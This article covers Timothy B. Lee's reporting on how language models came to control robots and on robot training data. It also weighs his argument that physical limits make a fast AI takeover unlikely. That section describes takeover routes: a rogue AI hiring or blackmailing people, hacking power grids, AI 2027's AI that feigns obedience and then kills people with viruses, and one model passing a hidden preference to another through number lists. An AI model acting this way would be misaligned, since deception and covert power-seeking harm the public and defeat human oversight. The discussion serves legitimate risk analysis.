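# Timothy B. Lee on robots, the physical world and the pace of AI progress

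## Lee's reporting on how language models came to control robots

Timothy B. Lee is a journalist in Washington, DC, who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter on how artificial intelligence works and affects the economy. In 2026 the newsletter ran a long series on robots, for which Lee traced how engineers turned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into software that moves mechanical arms. Lee has separately argued that superintelligent AI is unlikely to take over the world. Any connection between that argument and the robot reporting is an inference that depends on what robot models can do today and how quickly they are improving.

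Lee earned a master's degree in computer science at Princeton in 2010. According to his *About Me*, he worked for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox before leaving Ars in 2021 to write newsletters full-time. He founded Understanding AI in 2023. In a launch statement, *About Timothy B. Lee*, he recalled that ChatGPT had surprised him more than self-driving cars, image recognition or voice assistants had. He also called the recent pace of progress "stunning", so any doubts he has about robots do not come from a low opinion of AI.

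Robot Week, a series of five articles, appeared around the start of September 2026. Lee opened it in Understanding AI with the story of a $4,017 robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The series took nine months of work, in which Lee read dozens of research papers and a colleague, Kai Williams, made five reporting trips, including one to China. Williams wrote the second article, on the obstacles facing humanoid robots, and Lee wrote the third, on the models that control robots. The fourth, on training data, is probably by Williams, since it draws on a spring trip to China. The fifth, in Understanding AI, listed 19 robotics companies to watch.

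### How RT-2 turned a picture into a movement

A conventional factory robot repeats a motion that an engineer programmed. The robots in Lee's third-day article run on a robotics foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can control a robot in many tasks, including some that weren't in its training. Most of these models descend from work at Google in 2023, which Lee recounts in Understanding AI.

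In March of that year Google announced PaLM-E, a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also read images. It had 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. PaLM-E produced commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left". It was too large to run on the computers on board Google's robots, so it ran in a data centre, and a second, smaller model on the robot translated each command into motor instructions. The smaller model could draw on PaLM-E's knowledge of the world only through these short commands.

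RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, removed the translator. The team trained PaLM-E further until it produced the motor instructions itself. Google called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA, and the term became standard.

Lee explains the procedure with a can of Coca-Cola that researchers had placed on a counter beside photographs of celebrities. Google's software sent RT-2 the robot's latest camera image and asked what action the robot should take to move the can to Taylor Swift. RT-2 returned a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The 128, 91 and 241 controlled the gripper's position along the x, y and z axes, the 5, 101 and 127 controlled its rotation, and the 217 controlled how far it opened or closed. The leading 1, which Lee does not explain, indicates whether the attempt should continue or stop. The arm then moved a few inches, the camera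 took a new picture, and the software repeated the question with the new image. Even moving the can might take dozens of rounds.

A language model could do this because it already works by producing tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, and a whole number can also be a token. But it needed examples of the right numbers. Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. For 17 months, people controlled the robots remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation, to pick up objects, open drawers and put things inside. They completed more than 130,000 demonstrations, or about 600 per robot each month. Training a model to copy such recordings is called imitation learning.

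The robot moved the can toward Swift's photograph, although Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data. Karol Hausman, then a member of the RT-2 team, said in a March 2026 interview that this was when the idea "clicked". RT-2 also worked in unfamiliar kitchens, on cluttered counters and with objects new to it. But the contribution of text and pictures from the internet was fairly narrow, in that they helped the robot identify the target. The teleoperators had already recorded the same kind of movement, gripping something and carrying it across a counter, many times.

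Lee describes two more results that support the idea that broad training helps. Google built a second version of RT-2 on PaLI-X, a vision-language model not designed for robotics, and it performed about as well as the first. That suggests the benefit came from general knowledge of images and language, although PaLI-X had 55 billion parameters, and its size may have compensated for not being designed for robotics. A few months later, Google and a coalition of outside researchers pooled recordings from robots with different numbers of arms and joints. Their project, RT-X, showed that a robot gets better at a task when the training data includes other robots doing it.

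In the same interview, Hausman also called RT-2 "totally unimpressive". Its smallest version, with 5 billion parameters, produced about five actions a second, and the larger versions were slower. Ideally, a robot receives new instructions about 50 times a second. The low rate made the arm's movements jerky. In one of Google's videos, the gripper picks up a strawberry, lurches back and forth for several seconds and barely gets it into the bowl.

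### What Physical Intelligence changed

Hausman thought robotics would never be Google's top priority, so he decided it was the wrong place to develop the technology. He and four other members of the RT-2 team founded a startup, Physical Intelligence, with two people from outside Google. The company names its models with the Greek letter π, and its own list of releases begins with π0 in October 2024. It has published at least ten papers. Lee read every one he could find, along with 20 from other groups, and used them to describe how the whole field has developed since RT-2.

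To stop the jerking, the company's models produce actions in chunks of up to 50, which is one second of movement at 50 instructions a second. They generate each chunk with flow matching, a relative of the diffusion technique used in image generators. A language model has to finish one token before it starts the next, whereas flow matching works on the entire chunk in parallel. In the simplest textbook form, training blends a recorded chunk of actions A with a chunk of random noise N as tA + (1 − t)N, for some t between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to output A − N, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To control a robot, the network starts from fresh noise, with the camera image and the instruction as further input, and follows its predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a usable movement. The outputs don't have to be whole numbers, so a coordinate can be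 127.351, where RT-2 would have had to use 127 or 128.

By the end of a chunk, the robot is acting on an outdated image, and the next chunk may start in a different direction. Physical Intelligence developed a way to smooth the transition between chunks so that the arm does not lurch. In June 2025, it released a method for keeping movements precise when a large model responds late.

Lee explains in a footnote that the company trains recent models to output actions both as discrete tokens, in a compressed code named FAST, and as continuous values, from a flow-matching component it calls the action expert. Only the errors on the FAST tokens feed back into the underlying vision-language model, because the company found that corrections from the action expert tended to make that model worse. Training on FAST tokens also takes less computing power, so the company adds the action expert late. When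 the robot is operating, the system discards the tokens and uses only the action expert's output. Google, Nvidia, ByteDance and others have since announced VLAs that generate chunks by flow matching or diffusion.

Smoother motion doesn't fix a weakness of imitation learning that Lee calls compounding errors. People who demonstrate a task mostly do it right, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. One mistake puts the robot in a situation that its training barely covered, which makes further mistakes more likely. Even if each mistake didn't raise the chance of another, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a miss would finish a 50-step task on only about 60% of attempts.

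The usual remedy is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it learns by trial and error. It works badly when a robot starts with no skill, because a robot that never succeeds earns no rewards to learn from. The fourth-day article in Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot failed to learn when they rewarded it only for finishing the job. When they added rewards for partial progress, it learned after 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations to start from, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. Developers therefore tend to train a robot by imitation until it succeeds some of the time, then use reinforcement learning.

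Physical Intelligence took this route with π\*0.6, which it released in November 2025. The company had its robots do difficult jobs such as making coffee and folding laundry. The training algorithm used data from trials in which a robot worked alone and from trials in which a person watched and stepped in when it went wrong. The company reported that the new model made espresso and folded laundry better than earlier models. In another trial, at a chocolate factory, a robot folding boxes accidentally picked up two, pulled them apart and put one back on the pile.

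Lee compares the espresso video with the 2023 Coke can video and sees a great deal of progress in a little over two years. The difference is obvious, but companies choose which videos to publish, the two clips show different robots doing different jobs, and neither includes a failure rate.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 tasks that he thought would push the state of the art, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later Physical Intelligence announced that it had done ten of them. Williams reports in Understanding AI (2026) that people repeatedly guided a robot through each task, and the company then fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further, on the recordings. Turning a sock inside out required 176 successful examples, or around eight hours of data. The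 robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, and it succeeded 52% of the time. Physical Intelligence describes the tasks on its release list as ones it was able to "solve", which overstates that success rate. The result is still impressive as a measure of dexterity, since Holson had expected the tasks to remain unsolved for much longer. It is weaker evidence of generality, because the robots had practised each task beforehand.

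Picking up an object and putting it in a drawer has little economic value by itself. Useful jobs string many such actions together, and π0.5, from April 2025, was the company's first big step in that direction. Its developers trained it to break a goal like "clean up the kitchen" into steps like "pick up the blue cup" before generating the movements for each step. The company compares this to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model gets better results on hard problems by writing out intermediate steps. PaLM-E also split goals into steps, but a much smaller model carried them out. π0.5 does both, so it can use the general knowledge of a full vision-language model when deciding how to grip the cup. According to the company's release list, π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were entirely new to it.

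That model had no memory, however, and based each new action only on what the cameras showed at that moment. Lee gives the example of baking, where a picture of a bowl of white powder does not show whether the salt has been added. Storing all the footage would not solve the problem, because models perform worse when their context window, the material they can take in at one time, fills up with clutter. Several images a second can amount to hundreds of tokens a second, and at 300 a second, ten minutes of footage would take up 180,000 tokens.

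In March 2026 the company published a method with two parts. Its models divide each camera image into a grid of patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In the newer models those numbers also carry information from the same patch in earlier images, without increasing the total size of the input. The model therefore still has information about an object when the robot's arm covers it. Over longer periods the model keeps a running summary in words, for example that it has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl. The summary also helps when a robot is stuck repeating a move that does not work.

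Physical Intelligence says this method can handle tasks that take more than ten minutes, and Williams, in Understanding AI, gives the limit as 15 minutes. Lee doubts that a list of past actions would be enough for a job like repairing a car engine. The robot would have to gather information, form a theory of what was wrong, attempt a repair that might take many steps, and test whether it had worked.

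The next model, π0.7, followed on 16 April 2026. Besides a written step such as "pick up the blue bowl", it generates images of what each of the robot's three cameras should show once the step is complete, for example a gripper closed around the bowl. The model then uses these subgoal images as extra input when it generates actions. Lee reports that the images seem to improve the actions, and that they can help most with tricky tasks that are hard to describe in words. The component that makes them is derived from BAGEL, an image generator that could plausibly be called a world model. The term is used loosely for models that predict what will happen next. Researchers disagree about whether such models will replace VLAs.

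The company presents π0.7 as a "step-change in generalization". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how the model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training. The company sees signs here of compositional generalization, the ability to combine parts of familiar tasks into a new one. That would go well beyond RT-2, which mostly applied familiar movements to unfamiliar objects, but the incomplete air fryer attempt is weak evidence for it.

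On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of a service that lets outsiders use its latest models. Customers can upload data, fine-tune a model on it and run their own robots from the cloud. The emphasis on fine-tuning suggests that a new robot or a new job often still needs its own demonstrations.

### RT-2 as the GPT-3 of robotics

Lee begins the article with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. It could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each. OpenAI took two more years to turn it into ChatGPT, and developers took about another two to build agents such as Claude Code, which appeared in 2025. Lee says that people who knew where to look could see the technology's potential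 in 2020, long before products matched it. He argues in Understanding AI that RT-2 was the same kind of moment for robots. The increase in size was also similar. RT-1, Google's previous robot model, had 35 million parameters, and even the smallest RT-2 was over 100 times larger.

Lee puts no date on what comes next. If robots advanced from RT-2 at the pace language models advanced from GPT-3 to Claude Code, which took five years, capable general-purpose robots would arrive in about 2028. So far, robots are behind that schedule. ChatGPT was a mass-market product three years after GPT-3, while three years after RT-2 the leading startup in Lee's account was preparing to let outside developers try its models. An unreliable chatbot can also be useful because a person can throw away a bad paragraph in seconds, whereas a robot that fails half the time leaves something to clean up. And GPT-3 learned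 from text that people had already written, while most robot data has to come from new recordings. Investment should speed progress, however. At least 621 robotics companies raised about $31.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the last Robot Week article in Understanding AI.

Williams quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot within ten years of its first lab demonstration. Ten years after RT-2 would be 2033. By deployed, Brooks meant that a robot works by itself in the real world, using a method that engineers understand well enough to expect it not to break down. The chocolate factory trial came much sooner, and Physical Intelligence says that its partners already use its models on real-world problems. Deployment may therefore come earlier than Brooks's rule suggests, although a trial is less demanding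 than the deployment he had in mind.

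## Does the physical world make a rapid AI takeover unlikely?

Capable AI software has arrived well before capable robots. This gap is relevant to a common fear among AI researchers that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years (a fast takeoff), then gain lasting control over the world against human wishes (a takeover). Lee has argued since 2023 that this is unlikely, mainly because intelligence does not quickly bring power over physical things.

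### Lee's argument

Lee set out the case at length in November 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He began with chess, where computers surpassed people long ago. As a student in 2001, Lee and his teammates wrote a program that listed every possible four-move sequence, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best move. It beat their professor. The method works because the rules are simple and both players see the whole board, so more computing power improves play. Nobody can list the outcomes of a war or a product launch this way. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of the light bulb, and Lee thinks most invention is similar, in that the idea is a small part of the work and the rest is slow trial and error that needs other people's help.

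Lee put this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that covertly builds swarms of tiny robots and attacks everywhere at once. Lee thought building such machines would take years of experiments, and equipment as expensive as the tools that make advanced computer chips. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer would choose a structure that tolerates uncertainty, so that the parts click together like Lego and need little measuring. Engineers do choose such designs, but identifying them requires knowing how the materials behave, and that knowledge may not exist yet for a new kind of machine.

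Lee also argued that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be moved from one use to another. Knowing French literature, for example, doesn't help an AI design rockets. He therefore expected many AIs with different strengths, each built by or with the organisations that held the relevant knowledge. He thought armies and weapons makers would be "unlikely to share their knowledge with a rogue AI". He accepted that AI might eventually surpass people at almost all mental tasks, but he rejected the claim that a single system would do so fast enough to take over.

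In September 2025, Lee reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an Understanding AI article titled *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Lee wrote that the "weakest link" in their case is the claim that such an AI would gain great power over the physical world. They guess that it would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA and could then design life forms to order. But they also argue that engineers grow AI models by training and cannot predict what they will get. Lee pointed out that living things also grow, and that some may be too complex for anyone to predict without experiments.

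He added that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were smarter than Roosevelt and Churchill, but the politicians kept control because building the bomb required the resources of a state. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since those physicists weren't trying to seize power and couldn't make copies of themselves.

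The 2025 review does not mention robots. They enter Lee's argument in an essay from about May 2023, where he wrote in Understanding AI that a rogue AI would begin without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. He noted that there were "few if any robots with the agility and manual dexterity" to repair power lines or replace failing servers. Together with his later writing, this gives an argument in four steps:

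1. Intelligence alone does not supply knowledge or physical power.
2. Machines that act in the world lag behind software.
3. AI therefore changes the economy more slowly than its abilities on a screen would suggest.
4. A sudden takeover is therefore harder.

Lee holds that intelligence isn't enough, and he said in 2023 that robots were behind. On the economy, he wrote in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, around July 2025) that carrying out a major decision "almost always happens at the speed of the physical world". An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years. In a 2023 interview, *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong* (Faster, Please!), he cited the experience of the internet as a big reason not to expect mass unemployment.

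Lee also concludes that a rapid AI takeover is unlikely, but he bases this on a rogue AI's lack of resources and on competition between AIs. Readers have to infer for themselves that slow economic change makes a takeover less likely. That isn't a strong inference, because millions of firms may adopt AI slowly due to habit, cost and regulation, none of which would necessarily slow down a single AI system with a single laboratory. Readers must also assume that robots will still be behind when much more capable AI arrives.

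Lee has changed some of his views. In 2023 he suspected that AI would level off around human performance on many tasks, once it had absorbed what people know. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress* (May 2025), he rejected the forecast of a fast takeoff in 2027. Two months later he wrote that he didn't "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence". By September he expected progress over the next decade to be fast enough that people should start taking the possibility of superhuman AI seriously. He thought the first superhuman system would probably be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that rival labs would match it within months.

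His confidence about takeover hardly changed, with one reservation. He thinks AI-designed viruses are a serious threat and might justify tighter control of laboratories that can make them. Most of the argument doesn't apply to this danger, because a virus needs no robot army.

### Acting through people and computers

Many of Lee's readers objected that an AI doesn't need a body. One commenter at Understanding AI wrote that a person can earn money remotely and hire workers in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same, the commenter argued, or hack someone's email and blackmail them. Another described a warehouse where people pack items according to software instructions. They said a rogue AI in charge of it could mail drone parts around the country, then phone gullible recipients and get them to assemble the drones.

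Several readers made much the same argument as Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, whose essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* says that AIs no smarter than people could win by sheer numbers. In reply, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Even then, he argued, it would need a permit for its robot factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled recruits would work out what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a remote Pacific island would first require a port and an airport, which might take years and would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

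This is a good answer to an AI that tries to raise an army in secret, but a weaker one to an AI that people have put in charge of an ordinary defence company, which already has the permits and the staff. Lee concedes the point. In the same discussion, he called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. A reader replied that this would be very expensive because it gives up much of what AI and robots could add to the economy. Lee's optimism therefore depends partly on the difficulty of building things and partly on a policy that governments and companies may not adopt.

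An AI could also try to persuade people to help it. In his November 2023 essay in Understanding AI, Lee argued that an AI would be bad at recruiting helpers because it starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face. In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts about how well the scenario *AI 2027* had held up, one of its authors acknowledged that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, which supports Lee's view. But The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that even current chatbots sometimes convince people of supposed discoveries. A long private conversation may persuade people when mass propaganda doesn't, and an ordinary phishing email doesn't require friendship or a meeting in person.

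An AI could also do harm without persuading anybody. According to a textbook from the French safety centre CeSIA, keeping AI out of physical bodies limits direct harm but leaves digital harm possible. For example, a reader of Lee's 2025 review wrote in Understanding AI that the control systems for water and electricity have many security holes, so an AI could hold those services hostage. That could be a disaster, and extortion might give an AI a good deal of influence. But a blackout also threatens the computers the AI runs on, and it doesn't by itself give anyone lasting control. When another reader suggested that an AI could use traffic jams to keep people from voting, Lee accepted that AI might disrupt politics unpredictably but said this was far from human extinction.

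Lee argues that wars and elections can't be predicted and "hence" can't be controlled. A reader objected, citing a passage by the essayist Gwern Branwen on fusion reactors. The hot plasma inside them is chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds, yet simple control systems hold it together by reacting very fast. The example refutes Lee's inference by showing that fast reactions can make up for poor prediction. But the reactor's operators also have sensors and magnets all around the plasma. An AI would need similar access to a country before it could steer an election this way, and Lee argues that it would start without that access.

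An AI's lack of resources can be compared to a handicap in chess. Superhuman play can overcome some handicaps. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* notes that in 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down. The same post argues that an AI need not be better than people at everything to win a struggle for control. By contrast, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* holds that no amount of skill makes up for a missing queen. That depends on the opponent, since programmers have trained a version of the engine Leela that beats many club players without its queen. Nobody knows whether a rogue AI's handicap would be more like two missing pawns or a missing queen, and the answer would change as people gave it more access.

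Lee's last defence is that people can consult other AIs. He reckons a person facing a chess engine has about a 50/50 chance of winning if they run their own copy and play its moves. Similarly, governments could ask the second-best AI for help against the best. This defence fails if the AIs they consult are unreliable too. The Argument mentions an experiment in which one AI passed its preference for a particular animal to another through what looked like a plain list of numbers. The effect appears mainly between models built from the same base, so it would matter most for defenders who relied on modified copies of the rogue system. Independent models from rival companies would be safer to consult.

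Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Argument agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people would lose to an AI able to do anything any human has ever done, a description that already includes the ability to act. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding with acting. If an AI has to acquire the ability to act separately, how long that takes is a practical question.

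### Whether AI could speed up the physical world

A reader commenting on the 2023 essay disputed Lee's claim about experiments. The reader wrote that builders use simulation to get a skyscraper's design right the first time, rather than putting up buildings that collapse until one stands. Lee had argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket very quickly, but that any simulation leaves things out and only a test shows whether the omissions matter. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification.

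The skyscraper is a good example for well-understood technology, since engineers have more than a century of records on steel and concrete. It is less useful for judging new weapons or new robots. The reader also objected that if physical obstacles delay a takeover by a few years, that is a reason to prepare, not to relax. This objection is harder to answer. When someone asked in 2023 why a takeover had to be fast, Lee replied that his article was only about fast ones.

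*AI 2027*, the forecast that Lee rejected, describes how AI might shorten the delay. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. In the scenario, AI first automates AI research, and the resulting systems design robots at superhuman speed. The remaining obstacle is manufacturing. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of falling behind, create special economic zones where the usual permits don't apply. This directly answers Lee's point about local officials, because in the scenario the state wants the factories built. In the darker of the two endings, the AI pretends to serve people while the robot economy grows, then kills them with engineered viruses once it no longer needs them.

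The scenario bases its estimates of robot production on American car factories, which build about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month, and production might later rise towards a million. At the lower rate, it would take more than 130 years to build one robot for each of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. Even a million a month would take 13 years, so a sudden change requires robots that build more robots.

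Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate how fast AI and robots could expand industry in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots would replace the workers, and the stock of factories and robots could double about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The yearly doubling assumes that AI already does all the mental work and that robots can do all the physical work, but it doesn't require a great advance in the underlying physical technology. Starting from 1.2 million robots, a year's output in the *AI 2027* car-plant example, yearly doubling would reach 160 million in about seven years. That would be an unprecedented economic revolution, but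 governments would see it coming.

The stage in which AI directs people is in some ways a bigger problem for Lee's argument than the robots are, because it requires no robots. It does require people to follow instructions and their employers to accept AI management. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that a capable AI could organise its own adoption by a company, doing the technical work and even planning the training of staff. But he calls regulation a very strong argument that adoption will take longer. Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, pointed in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* to driverless cars, which were once due by 2017 and had reached only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities when he wrote.

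In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, examines mathematically when AI that improves AI could lead to singular growth, meaning growth that would head for infinity at a fixed date. This can't happen unless the time for each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If the first round took a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. A step that always takes at least a month, such as a physical experiment, would rule this out.

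That helps Lee less than it might seem. If each round took a month and doubled an AI's abilities, they would still grow by a factor of about 17 million in two years. Ord himself identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach a singularity. And software improvements may not need a physical step in every round.

### What 2026 adds

AI advanced very quickly in mathematics and software in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried new coding agents and said he had never felt so far behind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the AI industry has converged on coding and AI research, commonly expecting that AI good enough to do the research would soon lead to superintelligence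 in every field.

In 2023, Lee suspected that AI would level off at the frontier of human knowledge. He told a reader that in most domains, only contact with the outside world could produce genuinely new knowledge. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved, without laboratory work, which counts against his suspicion. But in mathematics and code, as in chess, a computer can check an answer without building anything. Progress has been fast in those fields and slower with robots, as one would expect from Lee's argument.

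In *AI 2027*, too, software comes first and robots follow, so the order of events in 2026 can't settle the dispute. Its authors have also had to revise some forecasts. In the Second Thoughts discussion, they said that AI had sped up AI research less than they predicted, mostly because they now think the speed-up was smaller to begin with. Seeing whether much better software makes robots improve much faster would tell us more.

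Slow progress in robotics is an important limit on AI takeover, because an AI that relies on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories can't keep control for long unless enough of them cooperate. It also slows economic change, though much less in office work than in physical work. But it offers little protection against a cyberattack, a virus made with the help of deceived laboratory staff, or a gradual transfer of control that people accept because the AI is useful. Lee makes a fairly strong case against a sudden takeover by a machine that starts with nothing, but it gives little reason to expect that people will stay in control in general.

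How long AI will need people to do physical work depends on whether developers can get enough training data for robots to handle unfamiliar jobs and places. It also depends on whether robot hardware can become capable and reliable enough to do those jobs without a person standing by.

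## Whether robots can get enough training data

Language models were trained on an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other purposes. Much of it was on the internet, and it was usable because a model that learns to predict the next word can learn from any sentence. A robot has to learn which motor commands suit what its cameras show, and hardly anyone had a reason to record the two together. Ryan Julian, who worked on robot models at DeepMind, adds in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that chatbots benefited from cameras, microphones and other devices that had long been recording the world digitally. Roboticists have had to develop much of their own equipment first.

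The largest open collection of robot demonstrations is ABC-130K, according to the fourth Robot Week article in Understanding AI. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as 134,806 recordings totaling 3,553 hours. In them, people control pairs of inexpensive robot arms to do 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets.

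### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then came to about one year.

The editorial doesn't define a year, but Goldberg gave a reading speed of 238 words a minute in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). Someone reading nonstop at that speed would finish 12.5 trillion words in 100,000 years, which is roughly what developers used for large models in 2024. At 2,000 working hours a year, the total would be only 2.9 trillion. Goldberg therefore almost certainly meant full years of 8,760 hours, which makes the target 876 million hours. ABC-130K contains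 148 days of data, so it would have to be about 247,000 times larger to reach the target.

The number of people needed to record the rest by teleoperation depends on how much data each hour of work yields. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appeared in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg gave a generous figure of eight hours of data for eight hours of work. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the yield for short tasks at about a third of that, because operators make mistakes and have to reset the scene. The table assumes a 2,000-hour working year and wages of $20 an hour.

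| Data from each hour of work | Teleoperators to finish in one year | Teleoperators to finish in ten years | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 438,000 | 43,800 | $17.5 billion |
| 20 minutes | 1,314,000 | 131,400 | $52.6 billion |

The higher wage bill is well above the $31.8 billion that robotics companies raised in the first half of 2026, but a large industry could pay it over ten years. Giving each of the 131,400 operators a $30,000 robot would add about $4 billion. Goldberg said that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away "at current data-collection rates", but that figure holds only if the rates never rise, and he said on the podcast that he was exaggerating to make a point.

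It is also unclear whether robots need 876 million hours of data. That figure is how long a person would take to read the text used to train language models. A person reads about 14,000 words in an hour, while three cameras taking 30 pictures a second produce 324,000 images, though most are nearly identical. Robot models usually start from a vision-language model, so they don't have to learn from demonstrations what a cup is. But Goldberg expects robots to need more data than chatbots because physical work is harder.

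Tests by Allshire and colleagues suggest that thousands of hours of data are not enough for reliable work with current methods. They trained several models on 7,000 hours of their own data and gave each model 50 attempts at each of three jobs. The best rates of complete success were 74% for throwing bottles into a bin, 35% for loading a dish rack and 2% for turning mugs the right way up. But data wasn't the only limit. With the same training data, changing how a VLA's language model passed information to the component that generates movements raised the bottle score from 0% to 67%.

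### Simulation

Companies can produce robot training data in a simulator, without a physical robot. They program a virtual copy of the machine, let it try a task millions of times and use reinforcement learning to reward success. In March 2025, Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, said it had trained its Figure 02 to walk this way and had obtained years of simulated experience in a few hours. The startup Skild ran a simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the resulting model kept a four-legged robot moving even after engineers sawed its legs in half. According to Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk in simulation.

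Walking suits this method because the simulator mostly has to represent the robot's own body, which the company designed, and its feet touching the ground. Developers can vary the simulated terrain thousands of times, so that a real floor is similar to what the robot has already trained on. Handling objects depends on finer details. Goldberg lists the shifting contact between gripper and object, tiny changes in the shape of both, and friction from microscopic surface features. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the resulting drop in performance when a robot moves from simulation to the real world.

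Picking something up is an exception. Goldberg's lab generated about six million example grasps from 10,000 digital objects, and the model it trained on them could pull almost anything out of a bin. For that job, Goldberg explains, a simulator needs little more than accurate shapes. Simulating tying a shoelace requires more than that, because both the lace and the fingertip deform.

Practice in simulation also works much better with human examples, as the hammer experiment in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) showed. The researchers used a simulated hand with 24 independently controlled movements, and hammering was one of four tasks. Without human examples, rewarding only a finished job failed in three of the four. Rewarding partial progress worked, but the hand then performed poorly when the researchers changed the size or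 weight of an object it had to move.

People recorded the hammering demonstrations in virtual reality with a sensor glove. Copying them wasn't enough, since the simulated hand often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail, so the researchers added reinforcement learning. For moving a ball to a target, this combination cut practice time from 98 hours to about six, an even bigger saving than for hammering. The experiment shows that a few demonstrations can make simulated practice far more efficient, but the team never tested the learned skills on a physical hand, so it doesn't show whether they would work on one.

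The Allen Institute's 2026 study addressed that gap. Ranjay Krishna, one of its supervisors, told Understanding AI that the team was betting on "large amounts of diversity in simulation". Software planned 1.7 million successful demonstrations in 94,200 virtual environments, totaling 5,704 hours. It varied the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions, and kept examples in which the robot failed and tried again. The researchers built their model, MolmoBot, on top of a vision-language model and trained it without recordings from real robots.

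The team then tested the model on a real arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. It completed 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had trained with more than 10,000 hours of real data. To check whether the data made the difference, the team also trained a model with the same design as the older π0. That version succeeded in about 47% of attempts, and π0 itself in 9%.

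This is strong evidence that simulation can teach simple handling, but the comparison somewhat overstates MolmoBot's lead, because part of that lead came from training with cameras in many positions. In the kitchen, where the camera was in a position familiar to π0.5, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts and π0.5 in 19. Doors were harder for MolmoBot. A specialised version opened 78% of them in simulation but succeeded in two of nine attempts in real buildings, partly because the robot's hardware kept failing.

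The study also gives a reason to doubt Krishna's explanation. Adding demonstrations improved a robot's ability to pick things up, but adding environments without adding demonstrations barely helped. The 94,200 environments may therefore have mattered less than the number of demonstrations, at least for this skill.

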